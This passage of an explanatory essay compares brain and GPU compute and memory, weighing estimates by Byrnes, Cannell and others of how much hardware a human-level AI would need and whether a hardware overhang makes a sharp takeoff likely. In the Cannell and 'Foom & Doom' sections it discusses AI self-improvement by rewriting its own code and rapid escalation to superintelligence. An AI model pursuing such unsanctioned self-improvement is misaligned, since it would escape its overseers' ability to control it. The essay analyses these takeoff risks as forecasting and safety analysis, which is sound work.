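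These numbers don't include memory, which is where brains and computers differ most. A synapse stores information and also helps compute, so a brain doesn't have to fetch its weights from a separate memory. If a computer needed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, storing one brain would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 1,000 GPUs with 100 gigabytes each.

Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information. That equals 100 bits a second stored permanently for 25 years, which he thought was, if anything, too much. He raised the figure to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his conclusion about gaming PCs, but the new figure fits it less well. A GPU that fetches 10^12 bytes a second can read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes only ten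 times, and the RTX 4090's memory can't hold 100 gigabytes. He can answer that most memories are dormant at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a hint to remember something they know.

Cannell thinks that a human-level AI would need roughly 1,000 GPUs to train, because of memory rather than arithmetic. As Byrnes understands Cannell's objection, a brain's memories might be highly compressible, but an AI that stored them in compressed form would need more computation to use them. Byrnes doubts this because he estimates that GPT-3, which stores information compactly, uses only a tenth as much computation for each "thought" as the corresponding part of the brain. But he counts a single pass through the network as a thought, so a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers would soon lose this advantage.

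A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* suggested that the brain uses a larger and sparser version of the circuits in language models. Such a circuit needs more memory but less computation, because only part of it is active at a time. The reply listed many researchers who would disagree that brains and language models have the same circuits. If the suggestion is correct, the same algorithm may take different forms on different hardware, depending on whether memory or computation is more plentiful.

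### Is the brain close to its physical limits?

Cannell has also argued that the brain is about as efficient as physics allows. Gietelink Oldenziel calls this claim radical in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. The claim places the brain on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, meaning no design could improve one of these without worsening another.

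The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If it performs 10^14 operations a second, each one uses as much energy as erasing about 70 million bits. The brain can be near the physical limit of energy efficiency only if each operation does far more than it appears to, or if sending signals reliably must take a lot of energy. Byrnes doubts that we can learn much about the brain from the Landauer limit, because neurons spend a great deal of energy moving signals, which doesn't require erasing anything.

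Even if Cannell is right, the brain's efficiency wouldn't set an upper limit on intelligence. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. A design on the Pareto frontier can also be much faster if it uses more energy, which a data centre can supply far more easily than an animal can.

The claim is a stronger argument against a sudden takeoff. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues against the idea that an AI could go from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's in days or hours. If brains are near the limit of efficiency, an AI that is already as efficient as a brain can't become 1,000 times more efficient by rewriting its code. But a human-level AI that is much less efficient than a brain still has room to catch up. By the earlier estimate, learning as efficiently as a brain would give a large model about nine doublings, enough for a substantial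 burst of progress.

### Does a large overhang already exist?

Byrnes expects the overhang to be enormous. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple and uniform learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, and that large language models make up for its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering. Once the algorithm is found, he expects one gaming GPU to be enough to train and run a human-level AI. The world's existing chips could then run hundreds of millions of these AIs. He also thinks it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, so takeoff could be very sharp even without recursive self-improvement.

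His estimate of training compute assumes that an AI could learn about as efficiently as a person. Twenty years of computation at 10^14 FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example. A project with 1,000 gaming GPUs could do the 20 years of computation in a week if it could divide the learning among them.

The brain is strong evidence that such an algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that people will find it soon or that it will need little work afterwards. Byrnes himself says that theories of the cortex contradict one another and have produced only toy models. He thinks the most likely way for his hardware estimate to be badly wrong is that researchers miss some important principle of the brain and compensate with scale. The first human-level AI might then be a crude program running on a very large computer.

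The table applies the estimates to the cluster from earlier examples, which delivers 10^21 FLOP/s. It assumes a million chips, each with 100 gigabytes of memory.

| Estimate | Hardware for one human-level AI | Copies on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10 million |
| Carlsmith's high estimate for synapses | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10,000 |
| Median forecast in 2023 | 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 3,300 |
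| Cannell's memory requirement | 1,000 GPUs | 1,000 |

Byrnes's revised figure for memory lowers the first row to one million. The last row may be too low if copies can share most of their memory, as copies of a language model do, although AIs that kept learning separately could share less. Even 1,000 copies on a single cluster would count as a hardware overhang by AI Impacts' definition. So if someone can write software about as efficient as a brain, the dispute over the brain affects how large the overhang is much more than whether it exists.

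In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a version of the argument that faster work on software makes takeoff safer by leaving less time for spare hardware to accumulate. If Byrnes is right, this argument has little force, because there is already enough hardware for an extremely large number of AIs. The argument is also weaker if Dettmers is right that chips have nearly stopped improving, because the overhang would then grow only as fast as companies can afford to buy more chips. Shulman and Sandberg expected a late takeoff to be sharp because they expected hardware to keep getting cheaper for decades, which Dettmers thinks won't happen.

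All of the numbers in the table are based on the assumption that existing chips suit the algorithm. Byrnes allows that one kind of hardware may be far better than another for the algorithm behind human intelligence. He thinks chips may have the advantage over neurons in some respects. For example, he regards the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, as largely a way to compensate for how slowly neurons send signals. But GPUs could also be a poor match, as they are for capsule networks. An algorithm that constantly reads small pieces of a very large memory might use only a tiny fraction of their arithmetic capacity. The world's existing chips could then be capable of far more operations per second than a human-level AI needs, and there would still be no overhang until somebody made the right chips.
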